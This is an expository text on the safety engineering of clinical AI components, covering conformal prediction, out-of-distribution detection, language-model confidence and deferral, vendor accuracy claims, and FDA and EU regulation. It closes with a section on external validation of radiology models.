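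Suppose the cut-off is 0.83, so the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 17%. For a patient with chest pain, the system gives probabilities of 55% for a heart attack, 25% for a torn aorta, 15% for acid reflux and 5% for a lung clot. The list therefore contains heart attack and torn aorta. The builder might let the system answer when the list has one entry and have it call a doctor when the list has several or none.

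If the new patient comes from the same population as the 499 calibration cases, the list is guaranteed to include the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. The score for the true diagnosis is then equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls in the first 450 is 450 ÷ 500, or 90%. This figure is an average over possible calibration sets. With any one set of 499 cases, the true rate will usually be between about 87% and 93%.

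The reasoning fails if future cases differ from the calibration cases. With a new scanner or a different mix of patients, the true diagnosis can fall past the cut-off more often, and the method has no way to detect this.

The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. If the list includes the true diagnosis for 91% of patients in a group that makes up 95% of cases, and for only 71% of the rest, the overall rate is still 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) summarises results showing that no method can guarantee 90% for every kind of patient without further assumptions, unless it lists every diagnosis. A builder can calibrate separately for a few chosen groups, but would have to collect about 10,000 cases to get 499 from a group that makes up 5% of patients.

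The guarantee covers the lists for all patients, but it can easily be misread as a limit on wrong answers among the cases the system answers. Among 1,000 patients, about 100 lists will leave out the true diagnosis. If the system answers only the 600 cases whose list has a single diagnosis, and all 100 failures are among them, about 17% of its answers are wrong.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) describe a related problem in *Unanimously Wrong*, with a language-model system that answers medical questions. A simple calibration aimed at a 10% error rate among the answered questions produced 15.7%. They switched to Learn-then-Test, which tries a range of thresholds on calibration questions, counts the errors among the answers at each one and applies the exact binomial calculation used for error limits. The method corrects for the number of thresholds tried and gives builders the limit they need, on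 the error rate among answers.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A component can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports. When its developers showed it an artificial X-ray containing an apple-shaped object, the model confidently labelled the object a prosthesis. *Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to flag such inputs before anyone sees the component's answer.

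Software can detect unsuitable images almost perfectly when they are obviously different from the intended ones. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, tested whether software could separate retinal photographs from other images, using about 61,000 images in total. Accuracy was between 98.5% and 100%, even for a simple method that relied on features such as a round shape and dark corners. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, reached 97.5% on the harder task of spotting side-view chest X-rays sent to a model built for frontal views.

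Easy test sets can produce high accuracy figures. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy on 50 brain scans and 50 other images. The other images were photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures. They included no brain CTs or damaged MRI scans, which a hospital is more likely to send by mistake. Even if the system caught all 50, the upper bound on the share of such images that would go undetected is still about 6%.

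In *OpenMIBOOD*, the broadest comparison, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) ran 24 detectors of unfamiliar input on 14 medical datasets. They trained three classifiers to identify dividing cells on tissue slides, instruments in gallbladder surgery and Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI, then fed them related but unfamiliar images. The simplest detector flags an image when the classifier's highest class probability is low. Its average AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones was 0.53, barely better than guessing. In one test, when the surgical classifier identified a grasper, its average probability was higher on unfamiliar images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs (94%) than on familiar images (79%).

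The best detector, which compares the network's internal features with those of the training data, averaged 0.96. But its developers' method sets its weights using examples of unfamiliar images, and a builder cannot collect examples of every kind the system might meet. The detector also did much worse on slides from the familiar scanner and institution that showed a different type of cell. It seems to have detected changes in equipment more than changes in disease, so a hospital that relied on it could get an alarm for every new scanner but no warning about a rare tumour.

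A component can get unfamiliar images right and familiar ones wrong. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether six detectors could find actual failures. The component they studied, already in use at a Texas cancer centre, outlines the liver on CT scans. Three expert readers judged its outlines on 500 scans and found 18 that needed major corrections.

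The best detector compared the outlines from five versions of the model and raised an alarm when their edges disagreed too much. It caught all 18 failures, whereas the model's own probabilities caught nine. It also flagged about 68 acceptable outlines, so roughly one alarm in five was real. Because the test included only 18 failures, the upper bound on the detector's miss rate is 15%. Setting its threshold required another 400 scans with 52 failures, and Bennett and colleagues warn that updating the model may require finding new failures and setting the threshold again.

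### Confidence and deferral in language models

A builder can ask a language model how sure it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 6.0 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.3 for GPT-5 and 12.7 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, 90.4%, but a gap of 9.4 points. Averaged over the models, the gap ranged from 4.1 points for skin disease to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine.

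A model can have a small gap between its confidence and its accuracy and still give no useful signal for when to abstain. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has no gap, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* reports a similar case, in which a language model predicted which patients would lose blood supply to part of the brain after a burst aneurysm. Its average confidence was about 74 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong, and about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong.

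Another approach is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, ran four models 20 times on each of 94 cases. The table shows each signal's AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Model | Stated confidence, first answer | Agreement over 20 answers | Both combined |
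|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 94 cases; the 95% interval for GPT-5's combined score runs from 0.67 to 0.87. Still, a signal that worked well for one model was close to useless for another, so a builder who changes models has to test the signal again.

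Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree does not catch a mistake the model makes every time. Wang and colleagues drew eight answers to each question from a small open model, Qwen3-8B. On a standard set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed for 59% of the questions, and 100 of these 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

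They then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong and in 3.3% to 5.5% of those where it had been correct. A change was therefore a useful sign of error, but most wrong answers did not change. Combining this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another allowed the system to answer 55% of the unanimous questions under a 15% error limit, with an observed error rate of 9.0%. With more calibration data, the system could meet a 10% limit, but it answered only 22% of the unanimous questions. These limits are far looser than the 1% to 5% in the emergency department example, though a stronger model might meet tighter ones.

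A model can also abstain on its own, but the models tested so far seldom do so when they should. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 multiple-choice questions with "insufficient information". GPT-4o chose that option 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 only 19.2%. The test is slightly unfair because the questions still included all the clinical facts, so a model that knew the answer might reasonably have hesitated to call the information insufficient.

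GPT-5's stated confidence was more useful than GPT-4o's, although GPT-5 looks worse in that comparison. It gave wrong answers with confidence above 80% on 18.6% of the questions, against 42.8% for GPT-4o. A system that accepted only answers above that level would let through fewer than half as many errors with GPT-5. In this test, a cut-off in the surrounding software would have worked better than leaving the decision to the model. Warning GPT-5 that the original questions might be missing details hardly changed its confidence, which fell from 81% to 80% under the strongest warning.

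Yang and Wu's experiment shows how much the choice of model affects deferral. They created 200 situations by presenting 50 synthetic patients with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence revealed. Qwen, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra did not all choose the same action in 137 of them. Once it had three quarters of the evidence, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen often kept asking for more.

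They also compared Qwen with and without the option to ask. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With the option to ask, it either correctly diagnosed or referred 14 of the 32 cases it had got wrong, but it no longer correctly diagnosed 43 of the 105 it had got right. Results for other cases got better or worse, and the overall rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed. The dataset does not record which cases a clinician should have taken over, so the experiment cannot show which model deferred best. A builder who wants to know that has to give clinicians a set of its own cases and ask which ones a clinician should take over.

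### Rejected images in Thai clinics

An early field study in Thailand showed that abstention can burden patients. The country had around 200 retinal specialists and about 4.5 million patients to screen for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away for reading, which could take up to ten weeks. A Google system was expected to give a result in under ten minutes.

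Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used a deep learning system to screen photographs of patients' eyes. The system had a strict standard for image quality and rejected many photographs taken under ordinary clinic conditions. Rejecting a blurred image is better than guessing, but it left the patient without a result. Even patients with healthy eyes might need more photographs or a journey to a specialist.

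In a larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, an ungradable image was enough for a referral, as was eye disease or poor vision. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred for one of these reasons. Retina specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, which few screening programmes could keep up permanently.

Rejecting images can also hide missed cases. Suppose 100 patients in a programme have the disease. The component rejects the images of 20 and detects the disease in 76 of the other 80, or 95%. A study that excludes rejected images will report a sensitivity of 95%, but if none of the 20 sees a specialist, the programme finds only 76% of cases. The builder should therefore test the quality check on images from the clinics that will use it, and follow up the patients whose images it rejects.

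### Capacity, deadlines and outages

Referring doubtful cases to a specialist works only if the specialist has time to read them. Suppose a screening service sees 120 patients a day and has one specialist who can read 30 sets of images a day. If the component refers 20% of cases, the specialist gets 24 a day and keeps up. At 30%, the specialist gets 36 and the backlog grows by six a day. If the component is down for one day, all 120 cases go to the specialist and 90 are left over. Even if the component then refers only 20% of new cases, the specialist can clear just six of the leftover cases a day, so the backlog takes 15 working days to clear. The builder should do this calculation for the busiest day as well as the average one, and decide in advance which patients can wait.

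The deadline for an answer has to include the time that safety checks take. In Wang and colleagues' system, the search for contrary evidence took a median of 114 seconds, on top of 72 seconds to generate the answer. That delay may be acceptable for a clinic letter but too long for a suspected stroke. The slowest cases matter more than the median, so the builder should measure how often the whole system misses its deadline under a full load. After several timeouts in a row, it is usually safer for the software to stop sending cases and tell staff that the component is down than to keep staff waiting on each case.

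The fallback has to keep working when the component fails. A second model on the same cloud service will probably fail in the same outage. A team that has relied on the component for a year may no longer have the logins, staff or practice to work without it.

A rehearsal can reveal problems in how staff handle a component failure. The builder switches the component off during a busy shift, with extra staff on hand so that no patient waits longer, and records how long people take to notice, how long they take to change over and how many cases nobody reads. The rehearsal should also include switching the component back on, because hours of stored cases may then arrive at once. Someone has to decide whether a flag on a patient who has already gone home warrants a phone call that night.

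## What vendors disclose, regulators require and buyers check

Builders usually get their first performance figures for a component from its vendor. These figures help them set thresholds and error limits only if they know what the vendor measured and on which patients.

### Taking an accuracy claim apart

Suppose a vendor advertises software that detects 97% of brain bleeds on CT scans. Even if the figure is correct, it may not predict how well the software will perform in a particular emergency department. The table lists what to ask about and answers that would weaken the claim.

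| Ask about | An answer that weakens the claim |
|---|---|
| Version | The vendor tested version 2 and is selling version 4. |
| Cases | Most of the bleeds were large ones from a specialist stroke centre. |
| Reference standard | One radiologist read the same scans, so any bleed that the radiologist missed counts as a healthy scan. |
| Threshold | The vendor set it so low that the software also flags a third of healthy scans. |
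| Exclusions | The vendor left out scans that the software could not process. |
| Comparator | The doctors who found only 90% had a few seconds per scan and no patient history. |
| Tester | The vendor's staff ran several tests and published the best one. |

The builder can quantify the effect of some of these answers. If 97% means the software found 291 of 300 bleeds, and the vendor excluded another 30 bleeds because the software could not process the scans, the software found 291 of 330, or 88%.

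For software that writes text, the builder also has to ask what counts as an error and whether the rate is per document, per sentence or per fact. Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading statement produced by generative AI. The two limits are equal, so a buyer would need to know how a critical error differs from a severe one, and also what unit each rate uses. If a summary has 20 sentences, one error per 100,000 sentences is one error per 5,000 summaries.

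By the rule of three, Pieces Technologies would need about 300,000 checked summaries without a severe error to establish a rate this low. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one reviewer. The company had generated 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, but unchecked summaries are not evidence of the error rate. An earlier company press release, marking the first million summaries, quoted its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, as saying that it was on track for less than one severe error per million. Showing that would take about three million checked summaries without a severe error, three times as many as the company had then produced.

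The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces and settled with the company in September 2024. In a press release, the Texas Attorney General's Office (2024) called the advertised figures "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending patient data to Pieces in real time. The press release gives no error rate measured by the investigators, so it is weak evidence of how often the software was wrong. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no penalty and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately.

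WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) summarises the settlement's terms. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also document the type of data or models it used in training, and disclose known limitations and any misuse that makes errors more likely. A builder can ask any vendor for the same information and write the answers into the contract.

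The vendor's advertising can also affect how carefully staff check the output. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes Pieces promoting software that drafts notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". Staff who take this promise literally will catch fewer errors, so the error limit has to be stricter.

### What the public record contains

A builder will find no public trial for most authorised devices. Lunde (2026) searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, matching the FDA's list and a radiology catalogue against ClinicalTrials.gov, a public trial register, and PubMed, an index of medical papers. Only 34 devices (2.5%) had a link to a registered prospective trial, one that researchers set up before collecting the data. Twelve had posted results, and three had a study of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death,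 illness or hospital readmission.

A search like this can miss a trial registered under a generic description or an old product name. It also treats all devices alike, although some need less evidence than others. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) argues that accuracy testing may be enough for software that only takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take, and that further studies could merely raise its price. Software that decides which patients a doctor sees first needs a trial more.

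George Siontis and colleagues examined the public information on 903 devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. A clinical performance study was available for 505 of them (55.9%), Hayes (2025) reports in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*. For almost a quarter, the company stated that it had done no such study, and for almost a fifth, the record did not specify whether one had been done. Of the 505 studies, 145 gave information by sex and 117 by age. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC were usually missing, so a builder often could not calculate a PPV from the public record.

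Two European reviews examined the published evidence on AI products for radiology. Van Leeuwen and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed papers on 100 products with a *CE mark*, which a device needs for sale in the European Union. They also asked vendors for papers and checked the vendors' websites. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the review for the 173 products on the market in March 2023.

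| | 2020 review | 2023 review |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with any peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence beyond the software's own accuracy | 18% | 31% |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |

"Evidence beyond the software's own accuracy" includes studies of radiologists working with and without the software, and of its effects on treatment, patients' health and costs. The 2023 figures in the last two rows of the table describe the 421 papers added since the first review. Both declines are small enough to be due to chance.

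Published evidence seems to build up slowly after a product goes on sale. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%. Judging from the totals, only about half of the 88 newer products had one. Early buyers are therefore more likely to have to rely on the vendor's private data or run their own tests.

Lunde found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 devices (0.9%), compared with 66% of products in Europe. Neither percentage shows how many products work. The gap is probably due mainly to what each search counted, though the products and markets also differ. Antonissen and colleagues accepted any original study that named the vendor or product, including retrospective ones, while Lunde's search centred on registered trials.

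A review of a single task is more useful to a buyer. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 CE-marked products that analyse lung nodules, the small spots that may be early cancer. Six had no peer-reviewed evidence. The review found 60 studies of the other ten, of which four tested the AI prospectively and none measured patients' health. The researchers also asked the vendors what each product could do, and ten of the 16 replied. None of the products was reported to detect nodules inside the airways or cancers that look like cysts, although two of the four screening guidelines the review examined cover both. A hospital following either guideline would need a radiologist to look for these on every scan, even if the software is accurate on ordinary nodules.

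A vendor may have tested its product without publishing the results. Antonissen and colleagues note that EU law requires clinical evidence for each product but that the evidence filed is not public. A regulator or auditor may therefore have seen good data that a hospital cannot see. Even a published paper may describe an older version of the product, or include too few diseased cases to establish a low miss rate. The builder should ask for the full test report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. If the vendor refuses, the builder has no basis for using the advertised figure in a safety calculation and should plan its own test without relying on it.

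### What FDA clearance establishes

Most AI devices reach the US market through a procedure called *510(k)*. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the *predicate*. Of the 903 devices that Siontis and colleagues examined, 877 took this route. Another 22 used the *de novo* route, which is for new types of device without a predicate. The strictest route, premarket approval, is mainly for high-risk devices.

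The FDA has cleared UpDoc, an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take under a plan set by their doctor. Its predicate, the existing device it was compared with for clearance, was an earlier insulin app called d-Nav. The maker tested UpDoc's software, its cybersecurity and whether patients and doctors could use it safely, but stated in the summary attached to the clearance letter that it had performed no clinical testing (FDA, 2025). The FDA cleared both apps under a regulation titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", so a device's official category can describe it poorly.

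Clearance allowed UpDoc to sell the app for the uses stated in the file, but it did not establish how many patients reach a safe blood sugar level with it. The FDA also states in its letter that clearance does not mean the device complies with other federal requirements, and that the agency does not evaluate "contract liability warranties". A builder therefore cannot infer from clearance who would pay for harm caused by an error.

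Siontis and colleagues consider the reliance on 510(k) a safety concern, especially for high-risk devices. A new device has to be equivalent only to its predicate, so if the predicate never had a clinical trial, the new device can match it without one. Testing the code may resolve most of the important questions about a well-understood calculation, such as a dose formula that doctors already use, but it cannot show how many cancers a classifier trained on images will miss.

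The stated use also limits what a builder can infer from clearance. Suppose a vendor has clearance for software that moves suspected bleeds up a radiologist's queue, and a hospital decides to leave scans unread until morning if the software doesn't flag them. The model is the same, but a miss now causes a much longer delay. The vendor's test may still be relevant, but the hospital has to set a new error limit and check whether the evidence shows that the software meets it.

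### European rules and their dates

In the EU, how much outside scrutiny a device gets depends on its risk class. Under the old Medical Device Directive, makers certified class I devices themselves, while class II devices required an audit by an outside organisation called a *notified body*. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found similar products in different classes, including software that detects blocked arteries in the brain. Two competing products could therefore both carry a CE mark even though only one had undergone an outside audit.

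The Medical Device Regulation replaced the directive in May 2021. It requires clinical evidence and continued monitoring, and moves most diagnostic software into classes that need a notified body. Older certificates remain valid during a transition that ends by 31 December 2028 for most diagnostic software. In the lung-nodule review, six of the 16 products still had certificates under the directive, and two of those were class I. A buyer should ask for the certificate and check which law and class it lists.

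The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for medical AI that needs a notified body's assessment. The maker must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. A company that supplies a component must agree in writing to give the maker the information and technical access it needs to comply, with an exception for some open-source components. Hospitals must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it.

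As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028, so a builder planning a launch has to check which date is in force. A contract can require the same disclosures earlier.

### Whether a cleared device already uses a language model

According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had clearance for what it described as the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. Three months later, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised no device using generative AI. The FDA's records on UpDoc do not show which account is right. The clearance letter, its summary and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describe an "UpDoc Agent" that collects blood sugar readings, meals and symptoms by voice or chat,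 but they do not mention a language model or name the technology behind the agent.

The FDA's documents are clearer that the agent does not calculate the insulin dose. Separate software does this from limits and rules that the doctor has set, and any later change to the app has to keep the calculation deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, reaches the same conclusion. It also cites a patent that describes a language model holding the conversation while a clinical algorithm sets the dose. UpDoc's claim is therefore plausible, but its support comes from the company and the patent. The FDA's documents do not show that the agency evaluated a language model as such. The app also manages treatment and does not make diagnoses.

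A fixed calculation can still give a wrong result if the agent records a wrong number. A patient might say "one fifteen" and the agent might record 150. UpDoc limits each dose change to 20% unless the doctor chooses otherwise, which would reduce the harm from a single misheard reading but would not reveal the mistake. A builder using a language model to collect data should have patients confirm the numbers on screen and should measure how often the recorded value differs from the spoken one.

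The term "foundation model" can cause similar confusion. It means a large model trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks, and such a model need not produce text. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* lists two products from Aidoc that help prioritise CT scans and that the FDA cleared in January and February 2026. Their public summaries describe a "foundation model-based" system, but that wording alone does not establish that either product contains a language model.

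### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might evaluate these devices. The agency states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy and does not consider whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out these ideas. The paper contains 26 questions, and the comment period closed on 19 October.

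The FDA's discussion paper places each function of a device on a grid, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). One axis is how independently the function acts, from giving general information, through advising a specific action, to acting under a clinician's supervision and then acting fully autonomously. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice on hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is near the bottom, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is much higher, although both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a specific instruction does not lower its position, and a device for patients may rank higher than one for doctors because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

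The higher a function ranks, the more evidence its maker would need. The first kind is *benchmarking*, or testing on many prepared cases outside live care. The FDA suggests ten elements, and a maker would choose the ones relevant to its device.

| Area | Element | Examples of what to test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Delay in sending a worsening patient to hospital; needless referrals |
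| Safety | Staying within the intended use | Attempts to manipulate the device; excessive refusals |
| Safety | Uncertainty and deferral | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical skill | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too early |
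| Clinical skill | Calculation | Doses by weight, unit conversions, impossible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Clarity for people with limited health knowledge; encouragement to over-rely |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Repeated runs, rewording, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Age and other demographics, dialects, accents, literacy |
| Multi-step action | Planning and use of tools | Failed tools; a human check before an irreversible step |

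The FDA would want makers to test the finished device as they intend to deploy it, since the instructions, search tools and filters around the model all affect its answers. A hospital that buys a general-purpose model because of its medical exam score has not tested any of these parts.

The approach borrows from medical training, where students pass exams before they treat patients under supervision. Exams work partly because students have not seen the questions. A language model may have been trained on a public benchmark, and the FDA names this contamination as a problem. The FDA also mentions test cases unlike real patients and benchmarks so easy for current models that they no longer distinguish good devices from bad ones.

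The paper suggests five methods for *clinical confirmation*, the step after benchmarking, in rising order of rigour and contact with patients. The maker can run the device on records of past patients or in a silent trial on live cases. It can also test the device with actors playing patients with set symptoms. Clinicians can judge the device's answers to real cases, with or without knowing where the answers came from. The most demanding method is a prospective study, sometimes with patients randomly assigned to care with or without the device. The FDA says not every device would need such a study.

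Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the paper suggests two possible comparators, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. The choice could change whether a device passes. If the panel would handle 95% of cases correctly, the median clinician 85% and the device 88%, the device passes against the median clinician but fails against the panel. The builder should choose the comparator before seeing any results. Graders should be independent of the device maker and the model's developer, and this would also apply to a language model used as a grader.

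### The disputed parts of the paper

The most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome, because it sells such companies help with getting clearance and had proposed a similar exchange to the FDA in 2024.

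The risk in the exchange depends on how quickly monitoring can find errors. Suppose a maker tests a component on 59 diseased cases without a miss, which is enough to rule out a miss rate above 5%, but the limit is 1%. Meeting that limit takes 299 cases without a miss, or 240 more. If the true miss rate is 4%, the component will miss about ten of those 240 patients. An emergency department that sees 100 such patients a year would take more than two years to collect them, while fifty departments sharing their data could do it in under three weeks. But they would have to establish the correct diagnosis for unflagged patients too, because checking only flagged cases will find no misses.

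In *Regulating a Moving Target*, the regulatory expert Lenz (2026) doubts that the exchange will happen. She notes that the FDA has previously offered to let later data fill gaps but has been reluctant to do so in practice. She also finds that the paper discusses how to test a device against acceptance criteria but omits the more basic question of how a maker should derive those criteria for software whose outputs vary. The harm calculation described earlier is one way to derive them for a diagnostic component, though someone must decide which wrong sentences count as a dangerous miss.

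Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticizes the grid for not specifying how much evidence each position requires, how positions correspond to the FDA's existing risk classes, or which generative AI products are medical devices. The law firm thinks formal guidance could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

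The paper also proposes a voluntary *master file* for foundation models. The model's developer would give the FDA confidential information about its design, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for subgroups and commitments to announce updates. With permission, a device maker could then refer to the file without seeing its contents. Applied Clinical Trials notes that the file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

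A master file could spare each builder from asking for the same documents, but it would help the FDA more than the builder. If the file records that the model often fails on children's doses, a builder who cannot read it will not know to test for that. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose such information and asks what would make the file useful. Large customers could give developers more incentive by refusing to buy models without this information.

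### Who should verify, and who is liable

The hospital and doctors' groups that lobbied the FDA in October 2026 want technology companies to be responsible for the safety of generative AI devices. This is practical because a vendor can see how it trained the model and can collect cases from many customers, while a doctor sees one answer at a time and has minutes to judge it. A doctor who has to repeat all the work to be safe also saves no time by using the device.

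Hospitals also struggle to notice the errors afterwards. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, explains that clinicians, patients and families have traditionally identified safety problems. But patients often cannot tell that a hospital is using AI, so they are unlikely to report it as a cause of harm. The institute wants health systems to look actively for such harm instead of waiting for reports.

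Developers can reply that they do not control how a hospital uses the product. A vendor cannot know that one clinic's scanner produces unusually dark images, that a manager has changed the threshold or that nobody reads the flagged cases at night. The developer of a general-purpose model may not even know that a customer has built a diagnostic device on it. The FDA's discussion paper places the duty to evaluate the finished device on its manufacturer, even when the manufacturer has little access to the model inside. In the Pieces case, the vendor had to correct its disclosures, and Texas Attorney General Paxton said that hospitals "must consider whether AI products are appropriate" and train their staff.

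Vendors and hospitals can reasonably divide the testing according to how much data each can collect. A hospital with 100 diseased cases a year would need three years to collect the 300 or so required to test for a miss rate below 1%. The vendor or device maker can more easily run that test once, across many hospitals, and share the full report. The hospital can then run a smaller test to find large local problems. With 60 diseased cases, it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss if the local miss rate were 5%, and would almost certainly see one if the rate were 20%. The hospital also has to check what only it controls, such as whether every scan reaches the component and whether someone acts on each flag.

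This division of work does not determine legal liability, which varies by country and can fall on several parties for the same injury. The builder should therefore agree with the vendor, in the contract, on who tests each new version, how much notice the vendor gives before a change, who keeps the records needed to investigate an error, and who pays if the vendor's stated accuracy turns out to be wrong. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, but would have more if it bought jointly with other hospitals.

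## Tests on independent data and silent trials

Even a complete and honest vendor report describes only how the component performed on the patients in the vendor's tests. To learn how it performs on other patients, a builder needs external validation, which tests the component on data from other places or periods.

### Early results in radiology

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran one of the first such tests on neural networks that read X-rays. They trained pneumonia-detection networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They then tested each network on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data and on X-rays from other hospitals, including a group in Indiana.

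| Training data | AUROC on new X-rays from the same source | AUROC on X-rays from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

Three of the five drops were too large to be explained by chance. The other two were for the single-source networks tested on the Indiana data, which included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so a moderate drop could easily have gone undetected.

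The AUROC of 0.931 is misleading even for the two hospitals it comes from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1% at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray, without using anything in the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Tested on each hospital separately, the jointly trained network had an AUROC of only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

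They confirmed the explanation by building training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. With equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When almost all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUROC rose to 0.899 at the original hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A builder who tested only at the original hospitals would have chosen the network that did worse in Indiana.

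Later studies found similar drops. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms, and 70 did worse on external data. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that 24% did substantially worse. The drops vary too much for a builder to subtract a standard amount from the vendor's figure.

### Why the results change

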